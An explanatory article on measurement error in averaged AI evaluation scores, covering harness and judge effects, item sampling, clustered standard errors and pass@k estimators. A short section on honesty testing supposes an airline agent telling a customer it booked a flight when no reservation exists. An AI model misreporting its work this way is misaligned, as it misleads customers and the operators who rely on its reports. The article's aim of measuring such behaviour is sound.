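# Measurement error in averages of repeated AI evaluations

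## What does an average of repeated AI tests estimate?

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks for an AI system, with a rule for scoring the responses. Developers publish the results when they release a model, buyers use them to choose between products, and people cite them in policy discussions. The published figure is usually an average. Most evaluations test language models, which generate text partly by chance, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often repeat the tasks and average the scores. Measurement error is the difference between that average and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Further testing reduces only part of this error and leaves the rest unchanged.

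### From a prompt to a score

A single question in a test is called an *item*. For example, a customer might ask an airline's automated agent for a seat on Tuesday's flight to Lisbon. A program called the *harness* sends the model the customer's message, the airline's rules and a list of tools, such as tools for searching flights and writing reservations. The model responds with a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request and returns the result, and this exchange repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. One complete attempt is called a *run*.

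To score the result, code can check the airline's database and record 1 if the right reservation exists and 0 if it does not. If the evaluator also wants to know whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly, a *judge*, which can be a person or another model, reads the conversation and grades it. A *test* is a collection of items like this one with their scoring rules.

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the software that lets a model act (the "agent harness", or scaffold) from the software that runs the test and adds up the results. It notes that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model together. A test therefore always evaluates a *system*, which is a model plus its settings, instructions and tools.

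### The average as a weighted sum

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, describe any evaluation as three operations: select the items, score them, aggregate the scores. For repeated runs this comes to

$$A = \sum_{r \in S} w_r\, x_r, \qquad \sum_{r \in S} w_r = 1,$$

where $x_r$ is the score of run $r$, $S$ is the set of runs that the evaluator's *inclusion rule* lets in, and $w_r$ is the *weight* of each run, its share of the average. With 100 runs and equal weights, every $w_r$ is 1/100 and $A$ is the ordinary mean.

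The *target*, $T$, is the quantity that $A$ is meant to estimate. Write $E[A]$ for the value that $A$ would average out to if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise endlessly in the same way. The error then splits in two:

$$A - T = \underbrace{(A - E[A])}_{\text{random error}} + \underbrace{(E[A] - T)}_{\text{bias}}.$$

*Random error* varies from one repetition to the next and averages to zero, but it can be large. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a model solved 11 of 15 retail customer-service tasks in one run and 13 in a second run with the identical configuration. *Bias* is the same in every repetition. Suppose the airline agent books the right seat in 70% of attempts when the reservation tool works, and this 70% is the target. If the test's copy of the tool crashes in one run out of ten, whatever the agent does, the expected average is 0.9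 × 70% = 63%, a bias of −7 points. For $n$ independent runs, the *standard error*, the typical size of the random error in the average, is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37 / n}$.

| Runs | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Range holding about 95% of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7 | 15.3 | 33% to 93% |
| 100 | −7 | 4.8 | 54% to 72% |
| 1,000 | −7 | 1.5 | 60% to 66% |
| 10,000 | −7 | 0.5 | 62% to 64% |

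At 100 runs the target of 70% still lies inside the range. At 1,000 it does not, so the extra testing has made the evaluator more confident of a figure that is seven points too low. (Real tests have many items as well as many runs, and their random error has several components.)

Many biases, unlike a crashing tool, leave no trace in the logs. In *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, Jo and Wilson (2025) write the score on an item as a true score, plus fixed effects of the question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context, plus random error. They prove that when a test's wordings are not independent draws from the ways a person might phrase each question, the scores cannot separate the true score from the wording effect, because adding any constant to one and subtracting it from the other leaves the data unchanged. To study the wording effect, they compared original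 questions with reworded versions, using seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, the original wording gave a systematically different score, by as much as 15 points, and the direction varied from model to model.

Their remedy is to average over many wordings of each question. When every repetition uses the same wording, the effect of that wording biases the average. Drawing a new wording for each repetition turns this bias into random error, which averaging can reduce.

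*Drift* is bias that changes over time or as systems improve. If every report is seven points too low, the differences between reports are still correct because the error cancels. But biases seldom stay constant. If the airline agent improves from 70% to 90% while the tool still crashes in one run out of ten, the expected score rises from 63% to 81%, so a real gain of 20 points appears as 18. If the next version also learns to try again after a crash, its expected score rises to 90%, and the report shows nine points of progress even though the success rate it is meant to estimate was already 90%.

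### Capability under stated conditions

The bias of −7 in the example depends on the choice of target. An airline whose real reservation tool crashes as often as the one in the test would want to know what share of customers end up with a seat. For that target, 63% is exactly right, so the same average from the same runs has no bias. "True capability" therefore has no numerical value until somebody states the conditions.

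The score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, measures how efficiently the player acts rather than the share of levels solved. According to the scoring guide from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, a system that takes 20 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 earns 25% for that level, the square of 10/20. The level scores are then averaged, weighted by level number, so in a game of six levels the last has a weight of 6/21 and the first 1/21.

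*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reports two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model on the same semi-private set of games, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The first score used "max" reasoning effort and the second used "high", but this difference does not account for the gap. At max effort, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and at high effort it scored 54.8% and 99.9%. The harness also affects how much extra effort helps, since going from low to max adds 45 points under the Standard harness and less than one under the Provider Adapter.

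ARC Prize uses the two harnesses for different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model does with the features its own developer built for it. The difference between Astra's two scores on these games is therefore a bias only if a reader uses one score to estimate what the other is meant to measure.

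OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which question matters more. OpenAI had argued its side in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%. OpenAI ran these tests itself and has an obvious interest in the higher number. It argues that its products run with those settings, so a test without them measures something no customer uses. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the plain conditions.

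Comparing averages that estimate different things creates an error that more testing cannot remove. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large gain over 7.8%, but switching harnesses between the two measurements added 37 points to the reported gain.

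Most harness effects are smaller than this one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a more typical case, in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another on the same programming test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many tests, the range of scores across models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across harnesses.

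Evaluators can't subtract a standard correction for each harness, because the same harness can help one model and hurt another. The Harbor regression gives each harness a single effect for all models, so these opposing effects can cancel and leave an estimate near zero. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks under two harnesses and found that neither harness was consistently better. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) also reports that the direction of the effect changes with the model.

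Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what this does to rankings, using 30,859 runs from 22 tests. Their measure is a reliability coefficient between 0 and 1: the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things under comparison. When those things are whole systems, each model tied to its harness, the coefficient lies between 0.935 and 0.994. When they are models, whatever the harness, it falls to between 0.148 and 0.841, on the same data. Nor do more items help much. As their number grows without limit, the coefficient for models approaches

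$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and $n_a$ the number of harnesses. The number of items has dropped out. By Hardy and colleagues' estimate, infinitely many further items would raise the coefficient by at most 0.097, because the leaderboard that supplied most of the runs had tried only two or three harnesses on each test.

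### The items on the test and the items they stand for

Even when everyone agrees on the harness and settings, a score of 80% on a mathematics test can mean either that the system solves 80% of these questions or that it solves 80% of questions like these. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), treats these as separate quantities to estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

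The same average can estimate both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but with different uncertainty. Suppose a system always solves 50 of a test's 100 questions and never solves the other 50. Every repetition gives 50%, so the average has no random error as an estimate of benchmark accuracy. But another 100 questions from the same population might have included 44 that the system can solve, or 57. As an estimate of generalized accuracy, the average therefore has a standard error of about five percentage points, and rerunning the original questions does not reduce it.

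NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, draws two practical conclusions from data on 22 language models. First, the usual formula, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives an interval that is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Second, two models can differ significantly on the fixed test even when the evidence is too weak to conclude that they differ on the wider population.

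All this assumes that the questions resemble a random draw from the population, which they often don't. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available datasets. It gives the example of a test built from AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. AIME problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a score on the test would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers. The score is therefore a biased estimate of generalized accuracy, and adding more AIME questions would not remove the bias.

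Going from a model's performance on "questions like these" to its "mathematical reasoning" requires a further inference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a capability a construct, a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly. Evaluators can only check whether several tests of the supposed capability agree with one another more than they agree with tests of something else.

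### Capability and honesty

The discussion so far has concerned *capability*, or what a system can do, but some tests aim to measure *honesty*, or whether a system asserts what it believes. In the airline example, suppose the agent tells the customer that it has booked the flight, but the database holds no reservation. The capability score for the run is 0, but the agent may or may not have been dishonest. It had good reason to believe its statement if the tool returned a false confirmation, whereas dishonesty is much more likely if the tool returned an error message. An honesty test therefore needs some measure of belief separate from the assertion, because a test that only counts false statements can't distinguish dishonesty from ignorance.

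### Inclusion, timing and weighting

For either kind of target, an evaluator can change the average without changing any score by choosing which runs to count, when to run them, and how much weight to give each one. In the airline test, leaving out the crashed runs raises the expected average from 63% to 70%. This removes the bias if the target is the agent's performance with a working tool, but creates a bias of seven percentage points if the target is the share of customers who get a seat. Running the test at night also raises the average if the tool crashes less when few people use it, as does giving simple bookings more weight than complicated ones if the agent handles simple bookings better.

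## How much uncertainty remains after many runs?

In the airline example, the standard error fell from 15.3 points at ten runs to 0.5 at 10,000. That calculation included only chance variation between runs. The score on a real test also depends on which items the test contains, the wording of the prompt, which harness runs the model and who judges the responses. Rerunning the same items in the same setup averages out the variation between runs but does not reduce the variation from these other sources.

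### Which repetition shrinks which part

Generalizability theory is a method from educational testing, where several examiners may mark several questions and each adds some error of their own. It splits the variance of a score into one part per source. A source's contribution to the variance of the average is its own variance divided by the number of independent draws from that source. For items, prompts and runs this gives

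$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_I} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_I\, n_P\, n_R},$$

where $n_I$ is the number of items, $n_P$ the number of prompt wordings and $n_R$ the number of runs per item under each wording. The variance $\sigma_I^2$ measures how much the system's chance of success differs between items, $\sigma_P^2$ how much its average score differs between wordings, and $\sigma_R^2$ how much its score varies from run to run on the same item with the same wording. Only the last term contains $n_R$. Harnesses and judges add terms of the same form, $\sigma_H^2/n_H$ and $\sigma_J^2/n_J$. There are also interactions: if two judges disagree about particular responses, for instance, the variance includes $\sigma_{IJ}^2/(n_I n_J)$, which shrinks with more items or more judges.

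Suppose a system scores about 60% on a test of 400 items. The variance is 0.16 between items and 0.08 between runs. These add up to 0.24, the variance of any right-or-wrong score with a mean of 60%. The variance between prompts is 0.0004, so a change of wording typically moves the average by two points. If we ignore interactions, the standard errors are as follows.

| Design | Model calls | Item part | Run part | Prompt part | Standard error (points) |
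|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 items, one prompt, one run | 400 | 0.00040 | 0.00020 | 0.00040 | 3.2 |
| 400 items, one prompt, ten runs | 4,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00002 | 0.00040 | 2.9 |
| 400 items, five prompts, one run on each | 2,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00004 | 0.00008 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 items, one prompt, one run | 2,000 | 0.00008 | 0.00004 | 0.00040 | 2.3 |
| 400 items, 80 for each of five prompts, one run | 400 | 0.00040 | 0.00020 | 0.00008 | 2.6 |

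Running each item ten times takes ten times as many calls as running it once and reduces the standard error by less than a tenth. Running each item once with each of five prompts takes half as many calls as the ten runs and reduces the standard error by more than a quarter. Using the same 2,000 calls to run more items once each gives an equal reduction, if the evaluator can find 1,600 more items. Dividing the existing items among five prompts takes no more calls than running each item once with a single prompt, and it still gives a lower standard error than ten runs with one prompt.

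The table treats the items and the prompt as draws from a wider population. If the target is the score on exactly these 400 items with exactly this prompt, the first two terms disappear, and the standard error falls from 1.4 points with one run per item to 0.4 with ten. Repeated runs are therefore a good way to estimate what the NIST report calls benchmark accuracy, but not generalized accuracy, which they estimate poorly.

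When an evaluation uses a single prompt, rerunning it does not reveal the bias from that prompt's wording. The variance between prompts indicates how large that bias is likely to be.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced AI evaluators to a correction that social scientists had long used for data that comes in groups. At the time, developers rarely put error bars on question-and-answer tests at all, and those who did usually treated every question as an independent observation. But DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of its questions. The clustered standard error allows for this:

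$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i<j} d_{ic}\,d_{jc}.$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, $n$ the number of questions, and $d_{ic}$ the difference between the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$ and the average score. The added sum runs over pairs of questions in the same cluster. If their scores are unrelated, the products cancel and the formula reduces to the ordinary one, while if their scores are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. Including this sum raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 for an Anthropic model on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions translated into ten languages.

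Repeated runs of one item also form a cluster. In the worked example, treating the 4,000 runs of the second design as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points instead of 2.9. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes the extreme case of a model that responds identically every time. Further runs then add no information, but counting them as independent in a significance test can make any difference between two models look arbitrarily significant.

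Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts. LeetCode's checker scored the 15,840 resulting programs. For the typical model, the interval from pooling all runs was 2.05 times too narrow for estimating performance on new problems of the same kind. It was also 1.96 times too wide for estimating performance on these 99, because pooling counts lasting differences in difficulty between problems as noise between runs.

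Clustering the standard errors does not make the usual interval reliable on very small tests. That interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, shows that such intervals usually understate the uncertainty dramatically when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.

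### Runs that vary together

Dividing the run variance by the number of runs assumes that the runs are like separate tosses of the same coin. They often vary more than that, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. One cause is a shared influence on a batch of runs, such as an overloaded server. If the scores of any two runs in a batch have correlation $\rho$, the average of $K$ runs with success rate $p$ has variance

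$$\frac{p(1-p)}{K}\,\bigl[1+(K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, ten runs in the same batch give as much information as 5.3 independent runs, and a thousand give as much as just under ten independent runs.

Buran and Čadek looked for this extra variation in results from the AIME 2025 mathematics problems and from Toolathlon, a test of agents that use software tools, in their 2026 workshop paper *Benchmarks as Random Variables*. Their basic model gives each system one ability and each task one difficulty, and treats each run as a coin toss whose chance of success depends on those two numbers. The model fit both tests much better when the success rate could vary around the prediction. This hardly changed the ranking of systems (a correlation of at least 0.995), but it showed that the standard approach had substantially underestimated the uncertainty, enough to affect comparisons between pairs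 of agents. Some of the extra variation may come from tasks that happen to suit particular systems, rather than from faulty servers or bad days. A model with one ability per system also counts this as overdispersion, and rerunning the tasks on another day would not remove it.

Correlated runs are hard to detect from a batch's results alone, because the results agree with each other. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had judge models grade the same responses three times to measure how consistent they were. At first, 99.8% of the repeated calls returned identical text, because the service between Anand and the models had stored each judge's first reply and sent it again. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

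A judge can also repeat a mistake without any technical fault, so five verdicts from one judge are a poor substitute for one verdict from each of five judges. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) used repeated verdicts on the same answers to estimate how often judges accept wrong answers. In all 42 settings, intervals that treated the verdicts as independent excluded the rate computed from human labels.

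### Judges, prompts and items

The variance formula has little practical use without estimates of its parts. Messing (2026) estimated them for several kinds of test in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The first was AILuminate, a safety test in which judges decide whether a model's response is acceptable. (Its publisher, MLCommons, paid Messing's salary for the work.) Four models responded to 36 prompts, and the items were the 141 prompt-response pairs left after three refusals were dropped. Three judge models rated these items, using up to five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repetitions.

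Differences in the judges' overall severity accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, differences between items within a hazard category for 20.8%, the judges' disagreement about particular items for 16.7%, and their differing reactions to the wording of their instructions for 12.4%. Repetition noise was large for individual ratings but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average, partly because the design had already averaged over so many ratings. Projections for other designs avoid this problem by varying the number of ratings. Compared with one judge, one wording and no repetition, using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% with nine times as many ratings. Using three judges, all five wordings and all eight repetitions would cut it by only a further 5%, with 120 times as many ratings as the original design.

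Three judges are a small sample for estimating how much judges differ. But dropping any one of them changed the combined share of the judge-related terms from 73% to between 68% and 83%, so no single judge produced the result. How much of the variation between judges counts as error again depends on the target. A buyer who wants to know what these three judges think has no reason to include it, and Messing notes that his intervals are too wide for that purpose. His method also doesn't show which judge is right, and adding judges doesn't help if they all err in the same direction.

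The results were almost the reverse for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that has an answer key and so needs no judge. Differences between items within a subject accounted for 72.2% of the variance, and differences between subjects for 7.7%. The variance terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. For the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions until the pool ran out and then adding wordings.

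That 2.7% depends on which wordings count as reasonable. Messing tried a fifth wording that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. He excluded it because it did not fix the answer format. If he had kept it and marked those responses wrong, the prompt share would have been 70%. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) report that paraphrasing alone changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, by up to 10%. Evaluators therefore have to measure prompt variance for their own test and models. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for estimating how many rewordings are enough.

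In Messing's safety application and a second one on political ideology, the naive standard errors, which ignore variation across judges and prompts, were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. More data makes this problem worse. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, Messing simulated an evaluator who replaces the voters with one judge and one wording. Messing took the average over all three judges and five wordings as the true value, without using the human votes. With 100 comparisons, the evaluator's 95% intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the one judge's result, which differed from that average. Intervals that allowed for variation across judges and wordings contained it at least 95% of the time.

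In comparisons between systems, judges cause error when they favour particular systems. Harshness applied equally to every system cancels out. Anand separated these two effects using 350,000 judgments by nine judge models. The limit that Hardy and colleagues found for harnesses also applies to judges. More items make a comparison more reliable only up to a point, which depends on the number of judges and how strongly each favours particular systems. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, a single judge drawn from the nine could reach a reliability of at most 0.600, however many questions the test had. The nine included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. Among the six current judges, the limit was 0.798 on MT-Bench and above the conventional threshold of 0.8 on the three other sets of questions.

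Changing the judges' question helped more than adding items or judges. When judges chose the better of two responses instead of awarding points, the limit for one judge rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so the evaluator has to present every pair in both orders.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It found that the variance from sampling new responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from grading, and it recommends collecting more responses rather than rerunning the judges. But it used the same three judges throughout, so its grading variance shows only how much that panel's scores vary between gradings. Other panels could still give very different scores. The three judges did agree closely, though, so new judges of the same kind might have added little variance on that test.

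### Harnesses and API providers

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are) for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but Epoch AI found the differences statistically insignificant and saw similar variation with a single setup. With 198 questions, one score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, so a six-point spread is unremarkable. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* nevertheless reported the range as an effect of configuration.

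Other differences were too large for chance to be a likely explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Changing the API provider, the company whose servers run the model, caused the widest swings. Epoch AI sent the GPQA questions to many providers of the same open models and averaged four runs for each. According to The Decoder's description of the chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% at two providers and below 40% at two others. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or truncated responses, and some allowed shorter outputs than they advertised. These problems affected new models more than established ones. Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after three retries as wrong answers, which made the gaps wider than its normal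 practice would.

Running an evaluation more times at a faulty provider does not remove the fault, because every run contains it. An evaluator can find the fault only by trying a second provider or reading the responses, and should then fix it. Averaging results from working and faulty providers makes sense only if the goal is to measure what customers get across the whole market.

The choice of harness is less obvious, since several can work properly and still give different scores. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the spread between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing estimated that the fit between a model and a harness typically moves the model's score by 3.5 points. When the intervals also included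 this effect and the choice of tasks, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. (The same variation biases scores upward when a developer tries several configurations and publishes only the best result.) Messing recommends treating any interval based on reruns alone as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

### When another run is worth its cost

Repetition can at best remove the run part of the variance. For a test with one prompt, Zhou and colleagues express this as a ceiling. Going from one run per item to infinitely many divides the variance by

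$$1+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_I^2}.$$

In the worked example, leaving prompts aside, this ceiling is 1.5, so endless repetition would narrow an interval by 18%. On the LeetCode problems the median ceiling was 1.34, so endless repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the typical model, and by 23% for the model that gained most. On about 80% of the problems, a model's five attempts either all succeeded or all failed, which left little variation for repetition to average out. A test with more problems of middling difficulty would benefit more. Miller works through a test whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Its run variance is 1/6 and its item variance is 1/12, so a second run cuts the total variance by a third, and endless repetition cuts it by two thirds. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2026) add in *Beyond the Singular* that several responses per item show how hard each item is,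 which helps to find faulty ones.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, which evaluators sometimes do to avoid run variance. At that setting, the model always picks its most likely next word. On a true-or-false test with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, every rate above 50% becomes 100% and every rate below it becomes 0. This removes the run variance but triples the item variance, which more runs can't reduce. If the rates are instead spread evenly between one third and 100%, the expected score also rises from 67% to 75%, which is a bias if people use the model at its normal temperature.

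Repeated runs reduce error more when comparing two systems on the same test than when scoring one system alone. If the same items are hard for both systems, most of the item variance cancels from the difference between their scores, and run noise makes up a larger share of what remains. Suppose that two systems like the one in the worked example are tested on the same 400 items with the same prompt, and that their success rates on individual items have a correlation of 0.8. With one run each, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, or 3.5 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Ten runs each reduce it from 2.4 to 1.4 points, a 40% reduction, compared with 9% for one system scored alone.

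This may explain a puzzling result in *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025). The study ran eight models three times on the 105 problems of AI4Math, a mathematics test, in English and Spanish and with or without a request to reason step by step. Going from one run to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%, yet in 10 of 12 comparisons a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the average of all three. *Do Repetitions Matter?* recommends at least two runs, which removed about 83% of these reversals.

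The evidence for that recommendation is weaker than it looks. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a swap in one close pair is enough to count as a failure. The study treats the ranking from the three-run average as correct, but that average includes the runs being tested, so agreement with it was bound to improve as runs were added. It is not known how often a second set of three runs would have given the same order. No result gained or lost statistical significance between one run and three. The study does show that close rankings from a single run are fragile at a temperature of 0.7. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) supports this with 30 runs per system, whose scores overlapped so much that comparing one run of each could reverse the order. More runs don't always settle a ranking, though. In Zhou and colleagues' ranking, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs remained unresolved after five runs with proper pairing,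 even though run noise by then made up only 6.4% of the variance of the typical model's score.

Whether to buy runs or items also depends on their prices. If a new item costs $c_I$ and a run costs $c_R$, the most precise design for a given budget uses

$$n_R^{*}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_I^2}\cdot\frac{c_I}{c_R}}$$

runs per item. When new items are free, one run each is best. In the worked example, an item that costs as much as 50 runs justifies five runs. On LeetCode, where run noise was smaller, five runs would be the best choice only if a problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as a run. Getting the number slightly wrong matters little: if problems were ten times cheaper than that, five runs would widen the interval by 9%.

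Repetition therefore suits small tests of expensive questions, and evaluators do use it there. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, in autumn 2025 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score for language models, used ten runs of the 30 questions in AIME 2025 and one run of the more than 12,000 in MMLU-Pro. If AIME had the variances of the worked example, ten runs would reduce the standard error on those 30 questions from 5.2 points to 1.6. The score would still have a standard error of more than seven points as an estimate of performance on similar questions.

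Evaluators need at least two runs on some items to estimate the run variance, because with a single run they cannot tell a hard item from an unlucky attempt. Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot of two or three runs on half the problems gave a usable estimate for the other half. Messing recommends a similar pilot that also varies prompts and judges. Few researchers report enough for readers to estimate the run variance themselves. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the evaluation was run more than once.

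The pilot also has to cover whatever the score is supposed to generalise over, such as languages. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025, *From tests to effect sizes*) tested four models on question answering in several languages, with five responses to each question. A model's average score had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points between languages, but only 0.4 to 0.8 points between repetitions in the same language. For a claim about multilingual ability, testing one more language would reduce the uncertainty far more than another repetition.

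## Should repeated attempts be summarised by the mean, the best or the worst?

After a system has attempted an item several times, the evaluator can average the results, ask whether any attempt succeeded, or ask whether they all did. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, start from the success rate $p_i$, the probability that a single run at item $i$ succeeds. For a test of $M$ items, the three targets are

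$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i,\qquad \text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^k\bigr],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i^{\,k}.$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent runs on an item succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. When $k=1$, both equal the mean, so papers often call the mean pass@1.

Suppose two systems each average 80%. One is erratic and has an 80% chance of solving each item. The other is consistent and always solves the same 80% of items but never solves the rest.

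| System | Mean | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Consistent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The erratic system fails four times in a row with probability $0.2^4$, or 0.16%, and succeeds four times in a row with probability $0.8^4$, or 41%. Repetition makes no difference for the consistent system. Any other system with a mean of 80% falls between these two, depending on how much its success rate varies from item to item.

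Which system an airline should prefer depends on whether it can detect failed bookings. If its software can spot a failure and safely try again, the erratic system is better, because a few retries will complete almost every booking. If nobody checks, the consistent system is easier to work with, because staff can learn which requests it can't handle and take those themselves.

Some measures lie between the best and the worst result. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes G-Pass@k, which requires at least a chosen fraction of the $k$ runs to succeed. If the fraction is one half and $k=4$, at least two runs must succeed.

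### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a few runs

The evaluator doesn't know $p_i$, only that the system succeeded in $c$ of its $n$ runs. Putting the observed rate $c/n$ into the formulas in place of $p_i$ gives a plug-in estimate, which is biased.

If a system succeeds on an item in five of six runs, the plug-in value of pass^4 is $(5/6)^4=0.48$. There are 15 ways to choose four different runs from the six, and only five of them avoid the failed run, so the share with four successes is 5/15, or 0.33. The plug-in value is higher because it allows the same run to be chosen more than once. A repeated run has the same result each time, which makes the system look more consistent than it is.

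Counting sets of different runs gives unbiased estimators, provided that $n$ is at least $k$:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs from $n$. Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimator in 2021, and Yao and colleagues later introduced pass^k and its estimator. The plug-in value for pass@k is too low on average. With one success in six runs, the plug-in value for pass@4 is 0.52 and the unbiased estimate is 0.67.

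Adding runs per item reduces the plug-in bias, but adding items does not. The erratic system's true pass^4 is 41%, but its plug-in estimate averages 55% with four runs per item, 51% with six and 41.6% with a hundred. The consistent system has no such bias, because its observed rates are exactly 0 or 1. The bias can therefore reverse a ranking. With six runs per item, the plug-in method would put the erratic system, at 51%, ahead of a system that always solves 45% of the items and never solves the others, even though the second system's true pass^4 is higher, at 45%.

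Putting the average success rate for the whole test into the formulas overstates pass@k and understates pass^k when success rates differ between tasks. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which a system succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of the tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for a mean of 35%. If every task had a success rate of 35%, pass@4 would be 82% and pass^4 would be 1.5%. The correct values are 69% and 10%. Evaluators therefore have to estimate pass@k or pass^k for each task before averaging.

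Multiplying observed rates gives an unbiased estimate of the product of the true rates when each observed rate comes from a separate set of runs. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) proves this for a version of pass@k in which each attempt comes from a different agent. The agents' observed failure rates can be multiplied without bias because chance variation in one agent's results does not affect another's.

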